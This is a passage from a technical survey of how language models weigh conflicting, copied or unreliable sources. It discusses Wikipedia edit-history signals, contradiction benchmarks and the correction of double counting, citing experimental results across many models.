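Some models favour the claim they read first, and others favour the one they read last. If an auditor always puts the encyclopedia first, a preference for the first document will look like trust in encyclopedias. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the order of the reports changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 43.7 points and GPT-6 Sol's by only 0.2. Testing both orders and averaging the results removes this error, but it can also hide a real preference, because a model that always picks the first answer will pick each source equally often. Schuster and colleagues found that models with a stronger position bias tended to show weaker source preferences, so their figures for source preference may be too low.

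Sources differ in writing style as well as name, so a model may be responding partly to style. The SMeL Test's imitation of 4chan, for example, reads very differently from its imitation of Wikipedia. When Ahdritz and Kleiman also tried pairs of real news articles, which were much more alike, GPT-4o's error rate on contradictions rose from an average of 20.3% to 28.8%. The models had probably been relying partly on style, though the two sets of documents differed in other ways too.

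In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace chat in which four sources estimated the same quantity, such as the share of customers a company kept. When one source disagreed with the other three without explanation, the models mostly ignored it. When the same source described a plausible method and quoted statistics, the models moved most of the way to its estimate.

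Statistics made a source more influential even when they were impossible. In one version, the source claimed a margin of error dozens of times smaller than its sample could support. Across the three subjects tested, impossible statistics kept about 74% of the extra influence that valid ones had. Yet when Pradhan and Goley asked the models to review the claim about customers by itself, every model found the mistake at least 95% of the time. In the chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said that "something seems off" and still gave the source significant weight. An auditor who compared real government reports with real forum posts might therefore mistake the effect of statistics for trust in government.

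To separate the effect of a source's name from the effect of writing style, researchers can put each name on both formal and casual text, so that half the formal reports appear to come from a forum and half the casual posts appear to come from the government. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) also calls for experiments that separate a source's authority from how persuasively its claim is written.

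Finally, the model may have learned the answer in training. If NASA and a conspiracy forum disagree about the Moon landings, a model can give NASA's answer without relying on NASA as a source. Models also vary in how much they rely on what they have learned. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) gives the GPT-4o family an average self-reliance score of 77.1% and the Llama family 37.7%. A model that seems to treat all sources alike may just be relying on its own answer.

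Invented facts solve this problem, but they leave out the real sources and questions that users care about. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* uses both. It first asked 13 models, up to GPT-5, for a number, such as the percentage of Americans who held some opinion in 1973. It then told the model that a real news site had given a different number, and measured how far the model moved from its first answer. It used 132 sites with published reliability ratings.

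The models changed their answers almost as readily for unreliable sites as for reliable ones. Larger and newer models were better at accepting claims that made their answers more accurate, but no better at favouring reliable sites. This makes the clear ranking of the invented sources less reassuring, because a model may prefer a government agency to a random username and still be unable to tell a careful news site from a careless one.

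### When a preference is justified

A model's preference for a source is justified to the extent that the source's record on that kind of claim supports it. Suppose an auditor checks a set of disputed opening dates, each with two possible answers, and finds that a government archive is right 90% of the time and a local forum 60%, which gives likelihood ratios of 9 and 1.5. If the two disagree about a new date and their errors are unrelated, the model should multiply the odds of the archive's answer by 9/1.5, or 6, relative to the odds if the sources were equally reliable. A model that multiplies the odds by 60 prefers the right source but favours it more than its record justifies, while one that leaves them unchanged ignores useful evidence.

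Because a source's record depends on the kind of claim, a good model's preferences should change with the subject. Khan and colleagues found encouraging signs of this. Models chose papers labelled as from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was health, but only 19% when it was computer vision. Schuster and colleagues say that no ranking of sources is right in every context, partly because special interests can capture institutions and marginalized people sometimes know things that official accounts leave out.

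How much a model should defer to a source also depends on what the model knows. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that no rule based on the source alone, such as a fixed table of trust scores, is optimal when the model's own competence varies enough. If a source is right 70% of the time, the model should follow it on subjects where the model's own answers are right 40% of the time, but not where they are right 85% of the time.

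The preference should also disappear once the content settles the question. A shop's reputation for low prices is a reasonable guide when one of its prices is missing, but not when that price and a competitor's are both known. Likewise, if an agent opens the manual cited in a well-documented forum post and finds that the post is right, it is prejudiced if it still rejects the post because it appeared on a forum.

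## Using a wiki's edit history, warnings and disputes

A source's name gives only a rough idea of how reliable any one of its sentences is. A wiki provides more evidence because its software keeps every revision, so a program can find out who wrote a sentence, what it replaced, how long it has stood and whether anyone has objected. Most of these signals are direct evidence of what editors did but only indirect evidence of what is true, so developers have to know what each one can show.

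Wikimedia Enterprise, the service that supplies Wikipedia's content to companies, sends what it calls credibility signals with every article. These include page protection, maintenance tags, facts about the latest editor and scores from machine-learning models. Wikimedia Enterprise tells customers in its help pages that the signals are not value judgments about good and bad edits, or decisions about accuracy. Although its introduction to the signals calls one of the scores "a strong heuristic for quality", the help pages are the safer guide.

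### The record for one article

Wikimedia Enterprise illustrates the signals with its record for the article "2024 Summer Olympics".

| Signal | Value | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Edit summary | "Attempting to simplify 'Nations' cell in infobox" | What the editor meant to change |
| Editor | 1,632 edits since October 2022 | Experience, and probably good faith |
| Revert risk | 0.72 | How likely other editors are to undo this edit |
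| Protection | New accounts can't edit until August 17, 2024 | Past or expected trouble on the page |
| Maintenance tags | None | No outstanding warning from an editor |
| Watchers | 527 | How many people might notice a bad edit |

This edit concerned one cell of the infobox, the summary table at the top of the article, which is more than 214,000 characters long. The revert risk is therefore irrelevant to almost anything a user might ask about the Games. Before using the score, a system should compare the latest revision with the previous one to check whether the sentence it plans to rely on has changed. If it has, the system can read the older wording too.

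The other signals also describe the page or its latest editor. When an experienced editor changes a table, a reader learns little about a paragraph that somebody else wrote three years earlier. The absence of tags is weak evidence too, since a tag appears only after somebody notices a problem and marks it.

### Why a likely revert is not a likely falsehood

Revert risk is a model's estimate of the probability that an editor will undo an edit. If the estimates are accurate, editors will undo about 72 of every 100 edits that score 0.72. They may undo an edit because its wording is clumsy, it broke the formatting, or somebody preferred the longer version it replaced. For example, another editor might dislike a simplified table cell on a busy page even if every number in it is right.

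To get from a probable revert to a probable falsehood, a builder needs to know how often reverted edits introduce false statements. Suppose that 10% of reverted edits of this kind do so, and 3% of the edits that editors leave alone. The probability that this edit introduced a falsehood is then

0.72 × 0.10 + 0.28 × 0.03 = 0.08

The 10% and 3% are made up, but a builder could estimate the real figures by checking a sample of past edits. The figures will vary a lot with the kind of edit. When a new account changes a date without giving a reason, a revert is much more likely to mean that the new date was wrong.

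A low score can also mislead, because the model learns from what editors have undone, so a falsehood that editors usually miss will score low. *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (2023) notes that early detectors used features such as the proportion of capital letters. These are good at catching text written in capitals, but the false biography of John Seigenthaler was in ordinary prose and stood for about four months. Wikimedia Enterprise also doesn't count incorrect information as vandalism if the editor added it naively.

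A revert-risk score may partly reflect who made the edit. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025) presents a similar model for Wikidata, a volunteer-edited database of facts, whose designers tried to reduce the model's bias against anonymous users. If a score is already lower because the editor is anonymous, a system that also discounts anonymous edits will penalise the editor twice. The designers also warn that people with access to the code could craft edits that escape detection.

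### Text that survives

According to Wikimedia Enterprise, an edit can earn trust only over several revisions, and a single revision is little evidence of reliability even when the most trusted editor made it. WikiTrust, a system that Adler and de Alfaro described in 2007, applied this idea by scoring each block of words. *A Wikipedia Literature Review* (2011) explains that the score depends on the article's revision history and its contributors' reputations. Editors gain reputation when other reputable editors leave their work in place, and lose reputation when that work is quickly removed by those editors.

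Suppose a newcomer adds to an article that the town's bridge opened in 1911. The sentence starts with little trust because its author has little reputation. If an experienced editor then revises the article and leaves the sentence alone, its trust rises, and rises further as others do the same. The newcomer's reputation also improves, so their next sentence starts with more trust.

The software has to track words even when they are moved, or deleted and restored. *Cross-language Wikipedia Editing of Okinawa, Japan* (2015) used WikiTrust to measure how much of each edit survived the next six revisions. It notes that WikiTrust credits restored text to its original author. Otherwise, someone who restored a page after a vandal blanked it would appear to have written the whole article. *TokTrack* (2017) is a dataset that traces the words of the English Wikipedia through its revisions, so researchers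 can look up how long "1911" had stood without comparing the revisions themselves. For a current article, a builder would have to run the same kind of tracking on newer revisions.

A claim's survival on a wiki is weaker evidence of its truth than it may seem. In Magnus's experiment, 64% of planted falsehoods survived for 48 hours, so surviving that long gave a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. The falsehoods that remain after two days are the ones people find hard to notice, so later checks will catch a smaller share of them. Treating every two days as an independent and equally effective check would therefore overstate the evidence, giving a ratio of 1 / 0.64¹⁰, or about 87, for surviving twenty days. A builder should instead measure how long known errors lasted.

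Counting revisions can also mislead, because six people who fixed commas elsewhere in an article may not have read the sentence in question. Even if they did read it, they may all believe the same myth. *A Wikipedia Literature Review* describes WikiTrust's score as a measure of how much Wikipedia's users believe the text.

Some editions of Wikipedia check edits from less trusted users before showing them to readers. *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (2022) describes the software for this, called Flagged Revisions, which displays the latest version that a trusted volunteer has approved. The volunteer looks for vandalism and obvious mistakes, so approval is a good reason to worry less about a very recent edit. But the volunteer could easily approve a plausible wrong date.

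### Missing and risky references

Wikimedia Enterprise also supplies two scores for an article's references. Baigutanova, Trokhymovych and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia*, describe the model behind the one called reference need. Of all the sentences that ought to have a citation, the score is the share that lack one:

uncited sentences that need a citation / (cited sentences + uncited sentences that need a citation)

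An article with 15 cited sentences and 7 uncited ones that need a citation would score 7/22, or 0.32. The model predicts which uncited sentences need a citation. Baigutanova and colleagues trained it on 100,000 sentences in five languages from featured articles, which editors consider Wikipedia's best. They treated a sentence as needing a citation only if it already had one.

The model has therefore learned editors' habits, which differ between languages. In most of the ten editions studied, the typical featured article has citations on 40% to 57% of its sentences. In German the figure is 23%, partly because German editors often list their sources at the end of the article. A high score shows that readers can't easily check an article, but it doesn't show that the article is wrong. For retrieval, the model's predictions for single sentences are more useful than the score for the whole article.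 The researchers have released the code that produces these predictions.

The other score, reference risk, is harder to interpret. Wikimedia Enterprise's *Parsing Wikipedia References with Quality Scoring Models* describes it as combining the quality of all the references on a page, using factors such as how long citations to a website tend to survive. The sample value is 0.74, yet a chart on the same page shows the average staying below 0.01 for a decade. *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia* (D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier measure of the same name, the share of an article's citations that point to sites editors have rated unreliable. Either the sample article is extraordinarily bad or the sample and the chart use different scales, and a builder should find out which before choosing a cut-off.

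Opening the cited source is better than scoring it. Wikimedia Enterprise now links the citations in each paragraph to the source's title and address, which makes this much easier to automate, but checking whether the source supports the claim is still difficult. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) assessed the support for nearly 50,000 claims in the opening sections of 1,500 articles about people, and for 100,000 claims in the rest of those articles. The evidence was often spread across several statements and was hard to find with standard retrieval methods. Checking a claim in an opening section takes an extra step, because the supporting text and the source's address are usually further down the article.

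### The community's list of rated sources

Editors of the English Wikipedia keep a list of sources whose reliability they have repeatedly discussed. When D'Ignazi and colleagues collected the list in March 2023, editors had rated 184 websites as generally reliable and 178 as generally unreliable. Another 125 were deprecated, 569 were blacklisted, and editors had reached no consensus about 137. The list covered 1,193 sites in total, while the articles in the study cited 376,566. When a site is not on the list, it is usually because editors have not discussed it enough.

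To cover more sites, D'Ignazi and colleagues tried to infer a site's reliability from how editors treat citations to it. They computed 52 features for each site, including how many articles cited it, how long the citations lasted, and how many users added or removed them. They trained a model on these features to tell the generally reliable sites from the unreliable, deprecated and blacklisted ones.

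The model's F1 score was about 0.80 for English and other large editions, was 0.65 for medium-sized ones, and varied among small ones. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model puts sites in a category where they don't belong or misses sites that do belong. How long a site's citations lasted was one of the best clues in every group.

The model predicted editors' ratings from editors' behaviour, so the result shows that the two agree. Part of the agreement may come from the list itself. Citations to poorly rated sources became noticeably rarer after the list appeared in 2018, presumably because editors used it to decide what to remove. Editors won't have removed citations to an unrated site for that reason, and the model could well do worse on such sites. A builder can still use its output as a starting estimate for an unfamiliar site before checking a sample of the site's claims.

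### Vandalism, errors, stale facts and disagreements

When two revisions give different answers, the edit history often shows why. Vandalism usually appears suddenly, without a source, from an account that has done similar damage elsewhere, and it rarely returns after a few reverts. An honest error may stand for years until someone corrects it, often with a reference, and nobody objects to the correction. A stale fact was once right, and its history is a series of values that each replaced the last, like a town's population after successive censuses. In a real disagreement, established editors keep restoring different versions, and the talk page contains arguments for both.

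These patterns are only clues, because a persistent vandal can look like a party to a dispute, and two established editors may be arguing over punctuation. The edit summary and talk page can help to distinguish vandalism, trivial disagreements and disputes over substance.

To connect a "disputed" tag with the argument behind it, De Kock and Vlachos (2021), in *I Beg to Differ*, looked for talk-page conversations that included the editor who added the tag and picked the one closest in time to the tag. This produced 7,425 conversations, and 88 of the 100 they inspected were real disagreements.

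In October 2010, Wikipedia's article on climate change denial carried a warning that its neutrality was disputed. On the talk page, one editor wanted to rename it "Criticism of Climate Change", and another replied that Wikipedia doesn't give fringe claims more credibility than they have. A model given only the warning might have inferred that the article's account of climate science was in doubt, when the editors were arguing about its title.

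Tags also go out of date. In *WikiContradict*, Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024) examined 261 tags warning of contradictions within or between articles and judged only 130 valid. Later researchers found that editors had already resolved many tagged contradictions. When a system sees such a tag, it should therefore look for the two conflicting statements and disregard the warning if it can't find them.

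### How often Wikipedia contradicts itself

Most contradictions in Wikipedia probably have no warning tag. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) estimates that at least 3.3% of the facts in the English Wikipedia contradict another statement there. The Stanford researchers drew 700 facts at random and used CLAIRE, a system built on a language model, to search the rest of the encyclopedia for conflicting statements. CLAIRE flagged 44 of the facts, and human checkers confirmed 23.

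The sample is so small that the true share of contradictions this method would find could be anywhere from 1.6% to 5.0%. The researchers call their estimate a lower bound because CLAIRE can miss contradictions. The estimate also differs from an error rate, because two contradictory statements could both be wrong, and two articles that repeat the same mistake don't contradict each other. A contradiction shows only that at least one of the statements needs correcting.

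Many of the contradictions are small. In a separate collection of 331, more than half involved numbers, and 23% of the total were off by one unit, often a year. In a more serious case, the article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer said his colleague Lúcio Costa was 29 in 1936, while Costa's article gave a date of birth that made him 34.

A system that retrieves only the Niemeyer article will report the wrong age, with a respectable source and no warning. Searching for a second article about the same person would expose the problem, but automatic methods are not very good at recognising real contradictions. They often confuse people who share a name or treat acceptable rounding as an error.

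### Questions made from reverts

In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) used edit histories to find facts that people dispute. They started with articles that Wikipedia lists as controversial and looked for three consecutive revisions in which the third was identical to the first, meaning somebody had undone the second. If the undone edit had replaced a single word, the old and new words became two possible answers to a question.

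Most reverts are not disputes about facts, so the researchers removed pairs that involved an anonymous user, to exclude vandalism, and pairs with nearly the same meaning. A language model wrote the questions, and human annotators checked them. This left 694 disputed questions. Leaving out anonymous users probably also removed some sincere disagreements, and the annotators agreed only moderately (0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

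The researchers compared these with facts that had changed over time and with "static" facts, which nobody had edited on Wikidata. They asked three seven-billion-parameter models every question, both with and without a passage containing an answer. In half the passages about static and changing facts, they replaced the original answer with a different one. The table shows how often a model switched from its own answer to the one in the passage.

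| Kind of fact | Llama 2 (%) | Mistral (%) | Qwen2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 78.4 | 70.5 | 61.5 |
| Changed over time | 61.0 | 51.6 | 44.8 |
| Disputed | 63.8 | 62.5 | 59.5 |

The models were least likely to accept a passage about facts that change, which is where retrieval is most useful. They were most likely to accept one about facts that never change, where the substitute answers were usually false. This is roughly the opposite of what a user would want. Marjanović and colleagues suggest that training exposes a model to several versions of a changing fact, and that this makes it harder to move the model to a new one.

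Among the changing facts, those with more edits were harder to update, but the number of edits and the researchers' other measures together explained only about 14% of the variation. The models were also small and are now old. A builder could still use the result by having the system check that its answer matches the newest passage when a fact has a long history of changes.

### How models answer when passages conflict

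Hou and colleagues turned the contradictions behind their 130 valid tags into 253 questions, each with two Wikipedia passages that support different answers. In one pair, the passages disagree on whether two or three monks know the secret recipe for Chartreuse. Other contradictions take some arithmetic to find. One passage on the sinking of the *Lusitania* gives 1,959 people aboard and 1,195 deaths, which implies 764 survivors, but the other gives a different number of survivors.

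An answer counted as correct only if it reported both versions and preferred neither. On the 48 questions that people graded, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters did this 10.4% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 6.3% of the time. Telling the models that the passages might conflict raised these figures to 43.8% and 10.4%. The models mostly picked one passage and ignored the other.

When asked directly whether the passages conflicted, GPT-4 found the contradiction much more often, about 88% of the time. But it also reported a contradiction in 56% of the pairs that the researchers had edited to agree, so its report of a conflict had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6.

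WikiContradict's rule that an answer must prefer neither version is also wrong for some contradictions. If a user asks how old Lúcio Costa was in 1936, a good answer gives 34, calculated from his date of birth. Under the rule, that answer would be only partly correct because it rejects the other article's figure. The rule suits cases where no available evidence favours either passage.

In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) make the right response depend on why the sources differ. Their benchmark, CONFLICTS, has 458 questions with real Google Search results, and experts sorted the questions into five categories.

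| Relation between the sources | Questions | What the answer should do |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | Answer directly, without hedging |
| Different but compatible answers | 115 | Combine them, without presenting a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Summarise the positions neutrally |
| Some sources are out of date | 62 | Use the newest information |
| Some sources are wrong | 5 | Ignore the wrong sources |

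Given only a question and the search results, models from 2024 and 2025 responded appropriately 59% to 68% of the time. They rarely failed because they lacked the facts. When a question had a single correct answer, their responses included it about nine times in ten. They did worst on conflicting opinions, where the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, gave a suitable answer only 36.2% of the time. Asking it to identify the kind of conflict before answering raised this to 73.3%, but it did slightly worse when the search results didn't conflict, because it sometimes hedged unnecessarily.

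When the researchers told the models which kind of conflict they faced, the share of suitable answers rose by 24 percentage points on average. With that information, the models could usually write the right kind of answer. Identifying the kind of conflict was harder for them, and none classified more than 65.3% of the conflicts correctly.

CONFLICTS has only five questions in which a source was simply wrong, so it provides little evidence about how well models handle misinformation. Cattan and colleagues think search engines keep most misinformation out of the top results, but that may not hold for a system that searches a single wiki or a set of forums.

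Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, propose a way to detect the problem in a finished answer. A model splits the answer into separate claims and labels each retrieved document as supporting a claim, contradicting it or irrelevant. One score is the share of claims with documents on both sides. The other is the average, over all claims, of

contradicting documents / (supporting documents + contradicting documents)

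If three documents say that a bridge opened in 1911 and one says 1913, an answer that states 1911 scores 1/4, where lower is meant to be better. An answer that says "sources give 1911 or 1913" can score 0, because each document supports part of it. In reports that GPT-5.4-Mini wrote from conflicting documents, about 51% of claims were supported by some documents and contradicted by others. Detailed instructions to hedge and mention disagreements lowered this only to 50%, but Liu and colleagues suspect that their method sometimes penalises careful answers by splitting them into one-sided claims.

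The scores treat every document equally, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. If three vandalised pages say 1811 and the town's archive says 1911, the correct answer scores 3/4 and the vandals' answer scores 1/4. A builder can use ConflictScore to find answers that need checking, but shouldn't train a system simply to lower it. In one of the researchers' tests, a model correctly said that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, then switched to the wrong answer after learning that several documents disagreed.

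### One question with five histories

Suppose a user asks how many vehicles cross a town's bridge each day. The Wikipedia article now gives 6,000, but an earlier revision gave 4,000. The right answer depends on what happened between the two revisions.

| What the history and talk page show | Kind of conflict | What to answer |
|---|---|---|
| A new account changed the figure twenty minutes ago without a source, and has altered numbers in other articles | Vandalism | 4,000 |
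| An editor opened the cited survey last year, found that it said 6,000, and corrected the article | Error, now fixed | 6,000 |
| The old figure cites a survey from 2009, and the new one cites a survey from 2025 | Stale fact | 6,000 as of 2025 |
| One survey counted weekdays and the other counted Sundays | Compatible answers | Both, with the days |
| Two established editors keep restoring different figures, from a council survey and a residents' group's count of the same week | Real disagreement | Both, with who counted |

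Even in a real disagreement, the two figures may not deserve equal weight. Suppose one of them must be right, both seemed equally likely beforehand, and the council's report has a likelihood ratio of 4 and the residents' a ratio of 2. The odds are then 2 to 1 in favour of the council's figure, a probability of 0.67. A good answer might put the better-supported figure first and still include the other: "The council counted about 6,000 vehicles a day, but a residents' group counted 4,000 in the same week."

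If a vandal has changed a figure on a wiki, mentioning both the original and the vandal's version would be a mistake. It would give the false number to every user who asked and imply that it had some basis. A system that hedges whenever two revisions differ would do this constantly on a busy wiki.

### Giving the record to a model

No published experiment seems to have given a language model a page's edit history or talk page and measured whether its answers improved. Marjanović and colleagues used edit histories to find questions, and Hou and colleagues' annotators consulted them to check tags, but both studies gave their models only passages of text. The best reason to expect an improvement is indirect: Cattan and colleagues' models did much better when they were told what kind of conflict their sources contained, and an edit history often includes that information. But experts who had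 read all the sources supplied those labels, and an edit history will sometimes be ambiguous or misleading.

A builder who wants a model to use a wiki's edit history should probably not paste in the raw record. Most of it concerns other parts of the article, and models often misuse numbers about reliability. The small models that followed a predictor described as never right might also misuse a revert risk of 0.72. Software can first find the history of the particular sentence and describe it in plain words: "This figure has stood since March 2019, through 84 revisions. It cites a 2009 traffic survey, which nobody has checked. No warning applies to it."

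Such a note should go close to the passage it describes, and perhaps again just before the question. Zhang and colleagues found that repeating the facts about each source after a scenario made one model much more responsive to them. The note should also record whether anybody has checked the citation, because a single score would hide that information.

Software can make some decisions without the model. If a sentence changed in the last hour and the edit has a high revert risk, the software can wait, or it can fetch the previous revision and give the model both versions. It can also drop a contradiction warning when one of the two conflicting statements no longer appears.

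Talk pages need more care because they are long and the editors writing on them are trying to win an argument. A short summary of each side's sources would be more useful than the whole discussion. Anyone can post there, so the summary should give weight to the documents that editors cite and very little to how often an editor repeats a point.

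## Counting mirrors and copies as one source

A search for the year a town's bridge opened might return ten websites that all give 1911. Their agreement would be very strong evidence if each site's writer had checked a different archive, but it would be worth no more than one report if nine of the sites had copied the tenth. A system that still multiplied ten likelihood ratios together would be double counting, or treating reports that share an origin as independent.

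### What ten reports are worth

Many real cases fall somewhere in between. Two newspapers may both rewrite the council's press release, for example, and one of them may also phone an engineer. Statisticians describe this overlap by the correlation between the sources' errors, written ρ (rho). It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the sources always make the same ones. For numerical estimates whose errors follow a bell curve with the same spread, k reports are worth

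k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent reports. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, take this older result as their starting point. Averaging k independent estimates divides the variance of the error by k, because the errors partly cancel. When the errors are correlated, the shared part doesn't cancel, and averaging divides the variance only by the smaller number in the formula.

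Ten reports with a correlation of 0.8 are therefore worth 10/8.2, or 1.2 independent reports. A thousand would be worth only 1.25, since the value cannot exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.1, ten reports are worth 5.3.

A builder can estimate the correlation between two websites' errors from claims that somebody has already checked. Suppose each site is wrong about 10% of the claims. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong about 1% of them. If both are wrong about 8%, the correlation is (0.08 − 0.01) / (0.10 × 0.90), or about 0.78, which suggests that one copies the other or that they share a source.

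The formula is only approximate for yes-or-no claims, for which Shao and colleagues calculate exact values. In their model, a source is either right or wrong, and several reports pass on its answer with occasional mistakes. Suppose the source is right 75% of the time and each report reproduces its answer correctly 80% of the time. A single report is then right 65% of the time (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2). If three reports agree, their combined likelihood ratio is

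(0.75 × 0.8³ + 0.25 × 0.2³) / (0.25 × 0.8³ + 0.75 × 0.2³) = 2.9

Three independent reports that are each right 65% of the time would together have a ratio of 6.4. More reports from the same source could never raise the ratio above 3 (0.75/0.25), because they can only show what the source's answer was, and the source is wrong a quarter of the time.

The table gives the exact values for three agreeing reports from one source, each right 65% of the time. Dependence here is the correlation between whether one report is right and whether another is.

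| Dependence | Worth in independent reports | Raises a probability of 0.50 to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.65 |

The bell-curve formula would give 1.88 and 1.36 for the two middle rows, which is slightly too high. Most of the extra value comes from the second report. At a dependence of 0.3, the second report adds about as much evidence as half an independent report, and the third adds less than a fifth of one.

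### How models respond to repetition

Most of the 13 models that Schuster and colleagues tested preferred government agencies as sources, and the researchers examined whether repetition could overcome that preference. They gave each model one table from an agency and a conflicting table from a social media user, then tried three ways to strengthen the user's side. Showing the same user's table twice moved the models' preferences by an average of 30 percentage points, and attributing the second copy to another user moved them by 34. Naming both users above a single table moved them by only 6.

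Repeating the first user's table adds no evidence, though a second user may well add some. The models nevertheless responded strongly to the repeated text and hardly at all to the second user. In both versions with a repeated table, every model came to prefer the social media claim to the government's. Further training worked better than telling the models that repetition should not influence them, which weakened the effect but usually didn't restore their original preferences.

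News reprints are a more realistic version of the same problem. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) asked four models to judge claims about invented people, so the models could rely only on the reports in the prompt. The reports came from invented outlets, and in some versions a note said they were all reprints of one wire story (an article that a news agency supplies to many papers). The table shows how often the models accepted false claims.

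| Model | One report (%) | Three reprints (%) | Three reprints and the note (%) | Three different wordings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6 | 71 | 74 | 34 |
| phi4 | 21 | 90 | 82 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 79 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 0 | 100 |

Llama 3.2 and phi4 made the mistake of accepting a false claim much more often after seeing the same report again, and they ignored the note. Accepting a false claim was not in itself a mistake, because the models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted most claims after one report, so copies could not raise its acceptance rate much.

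Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that consistently responded to the note, but it overreacted. If three reprints count as one source, it should have accepted the claims about as often as it did after a single report, which was 64% of the time. It accepted none of them, not even the true ones. It apparently treated the note as a warning about the story. A correct note about copying could therefore make such a model reject accurate news.

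The number of outlets mattered as well as the number of copies. When all three reprints came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the false claims and phi4 accepted 62%. Replacing the note with a table listing each report's outlet and the number of the original wire story worked better for Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which accepted 42% and 49% of the false claims, but made no real difference to phi4.

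These models were all fairly old by late 2026, and two of them are small. More copies didn't always have more influence. With ten reprints, acceptance fell to 44% for Llama 3.2 and 50% for phi4, though part of phi4's drop came from answers that ran past the length limit before reaching a verdict. Given these results, a builder can't assume a model will discount copies, but the tests don't measure how much copies affect the newest models.

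### Why "count each source once" can backfire

An obvious remedy is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested this on four newer models with 2,976 invented cases. Each case had an unknown yes-or-no fact and three reports from each of two sources. The prompt stated which source each report came from, how reliable the reports were and how dependent they were, so the researchers could calculate the correct probability. Each model answered with and without an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source.

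Even a model that follows the instruction perfectly discards evidence whenever the later reports add information. The table compares the instruction with counting every report in full and with counting each source's majority answer once. The table converts the researchers' scores into a typical error, the square root of the average squared distance from the correct probability.

| Rule | Dependence 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
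|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every report in full | 0 points | 10 | 14 | 17 |
| Count each source's earliest report | 21 points | 15 | 11 | 0 |
| Count each source's majority answer once | 14 points | 7 | 3 | 0 |

Reports from one source can easily have a dependence of 0 when the "source" is a website. Twenty dishwasher owners who post on Reddit have twenty different machines, so a system that counts reddit.com once would throw away nineteen of their reports.

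Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probabilities without the instruction. Both models followed the instruction perfectly when they were given it, so it raised their typical error from less than 1 point to 21 when the reports were independent. It made no difference when the reports were complete copies, because both models had already counted those correctly.

Claude Haiku 5.5 tended to overcount, treating three fully dependent reports as worth 2.9 independent ones. The instruction reduced its typical error on such reports from 18 points to 3, but increased its error on independent reports from 12 to 21.

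GPT-6 Luna, by contrast, often ignored the reports and repeated the starting probability given in the prompt. When the reports were independent, the instruction lowered its typical error from 28 points to 25. But Luna gave the rule's answer only once in the 415 cases where that answer differed from the starting probability. Its improvement came from moving away from the starting probability, often in the right direction.

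The same instruction can therefore help a model that counts sources badly and harm one that counts them well. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reports a similar pattern for evidence in general, where the same evidence improves weaker models' answers and worsens those of stronger models. A builder who checked only whether models obeyed the instruction would have given Opus 5.5 and Sol perfect scores in the cases where the instruction harmed their answers most.

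Shao and colleagues also tried a gentler note, telling the models that a copy or rewording adds nothing, that a different report from the same source may add something, and that they should avoid counting too much or too little. This did almost no harm to any of the four models, but it helped Haiku much less with complete copies. The gentler note is probably the safer default, but a builder should compare the model's answers with each note and with no note, using claims whose truth is known.

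The test was easier than real retrieval because the prompts included the exact reliability and dependence. With those numbers, Opus 5.5 and Sol both matched the exact answer in all 998 cases. When the researchers replaced most of the numbers with a verbal description of the dependence, Opus 5.5 matched it in 319 cases and Sol in 435. Missing the exact answer isn't necessarily a sign of poor reasoning when the prompt omits information needed to calculate it, but a retrieval system will usually lack that information too.

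### Removing copies before the model sees them

Software can also find the copies and show the model only one report from each group, which doesn't depend on the model understanding a note. Metales and colleagues first measured how common copying was in a sample of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019. Their detector matched 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy from another outlet. The sample held only about 28% of the full collection, so the share in the full collection was probably higher.

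They then labelled 150 of the matched pairs. Fifty-two came from news agencies, 40 from outlets with the same owner and 22 from other licensed content. Eight reproduced a press release, and one republished another outlet's article. The remaining 27 were false matches caused by shared text such as login pages. Ignoring lines that appeared in at least 20 articles removed most of them. A builder looking for Wikipedia mirrors would have the same problem with menus and licence notices.

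The detector breaks each article into overlapping sequences of five words. It measures similarity as

sequences in both articles / distinct sequences in either article

and links articles that score at least 0.6. In a test with lightly edited reprints, it caught 92%. But changing every fifth word is enough to break every five-word sequence. When three language models each reworded 200 articles, the detector caught none of the 600 rewrites, even though the models had been told to keep every fact, name and number.

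Comparing meanings instead of words creates a different problem, because two reporters who independently cover the same fire will write articles with similar meanings. Metales and colleagues therefore checked whether the later article contained new details. Their score is

names, dates, numbers and quotations only in the later article / all those in the later article

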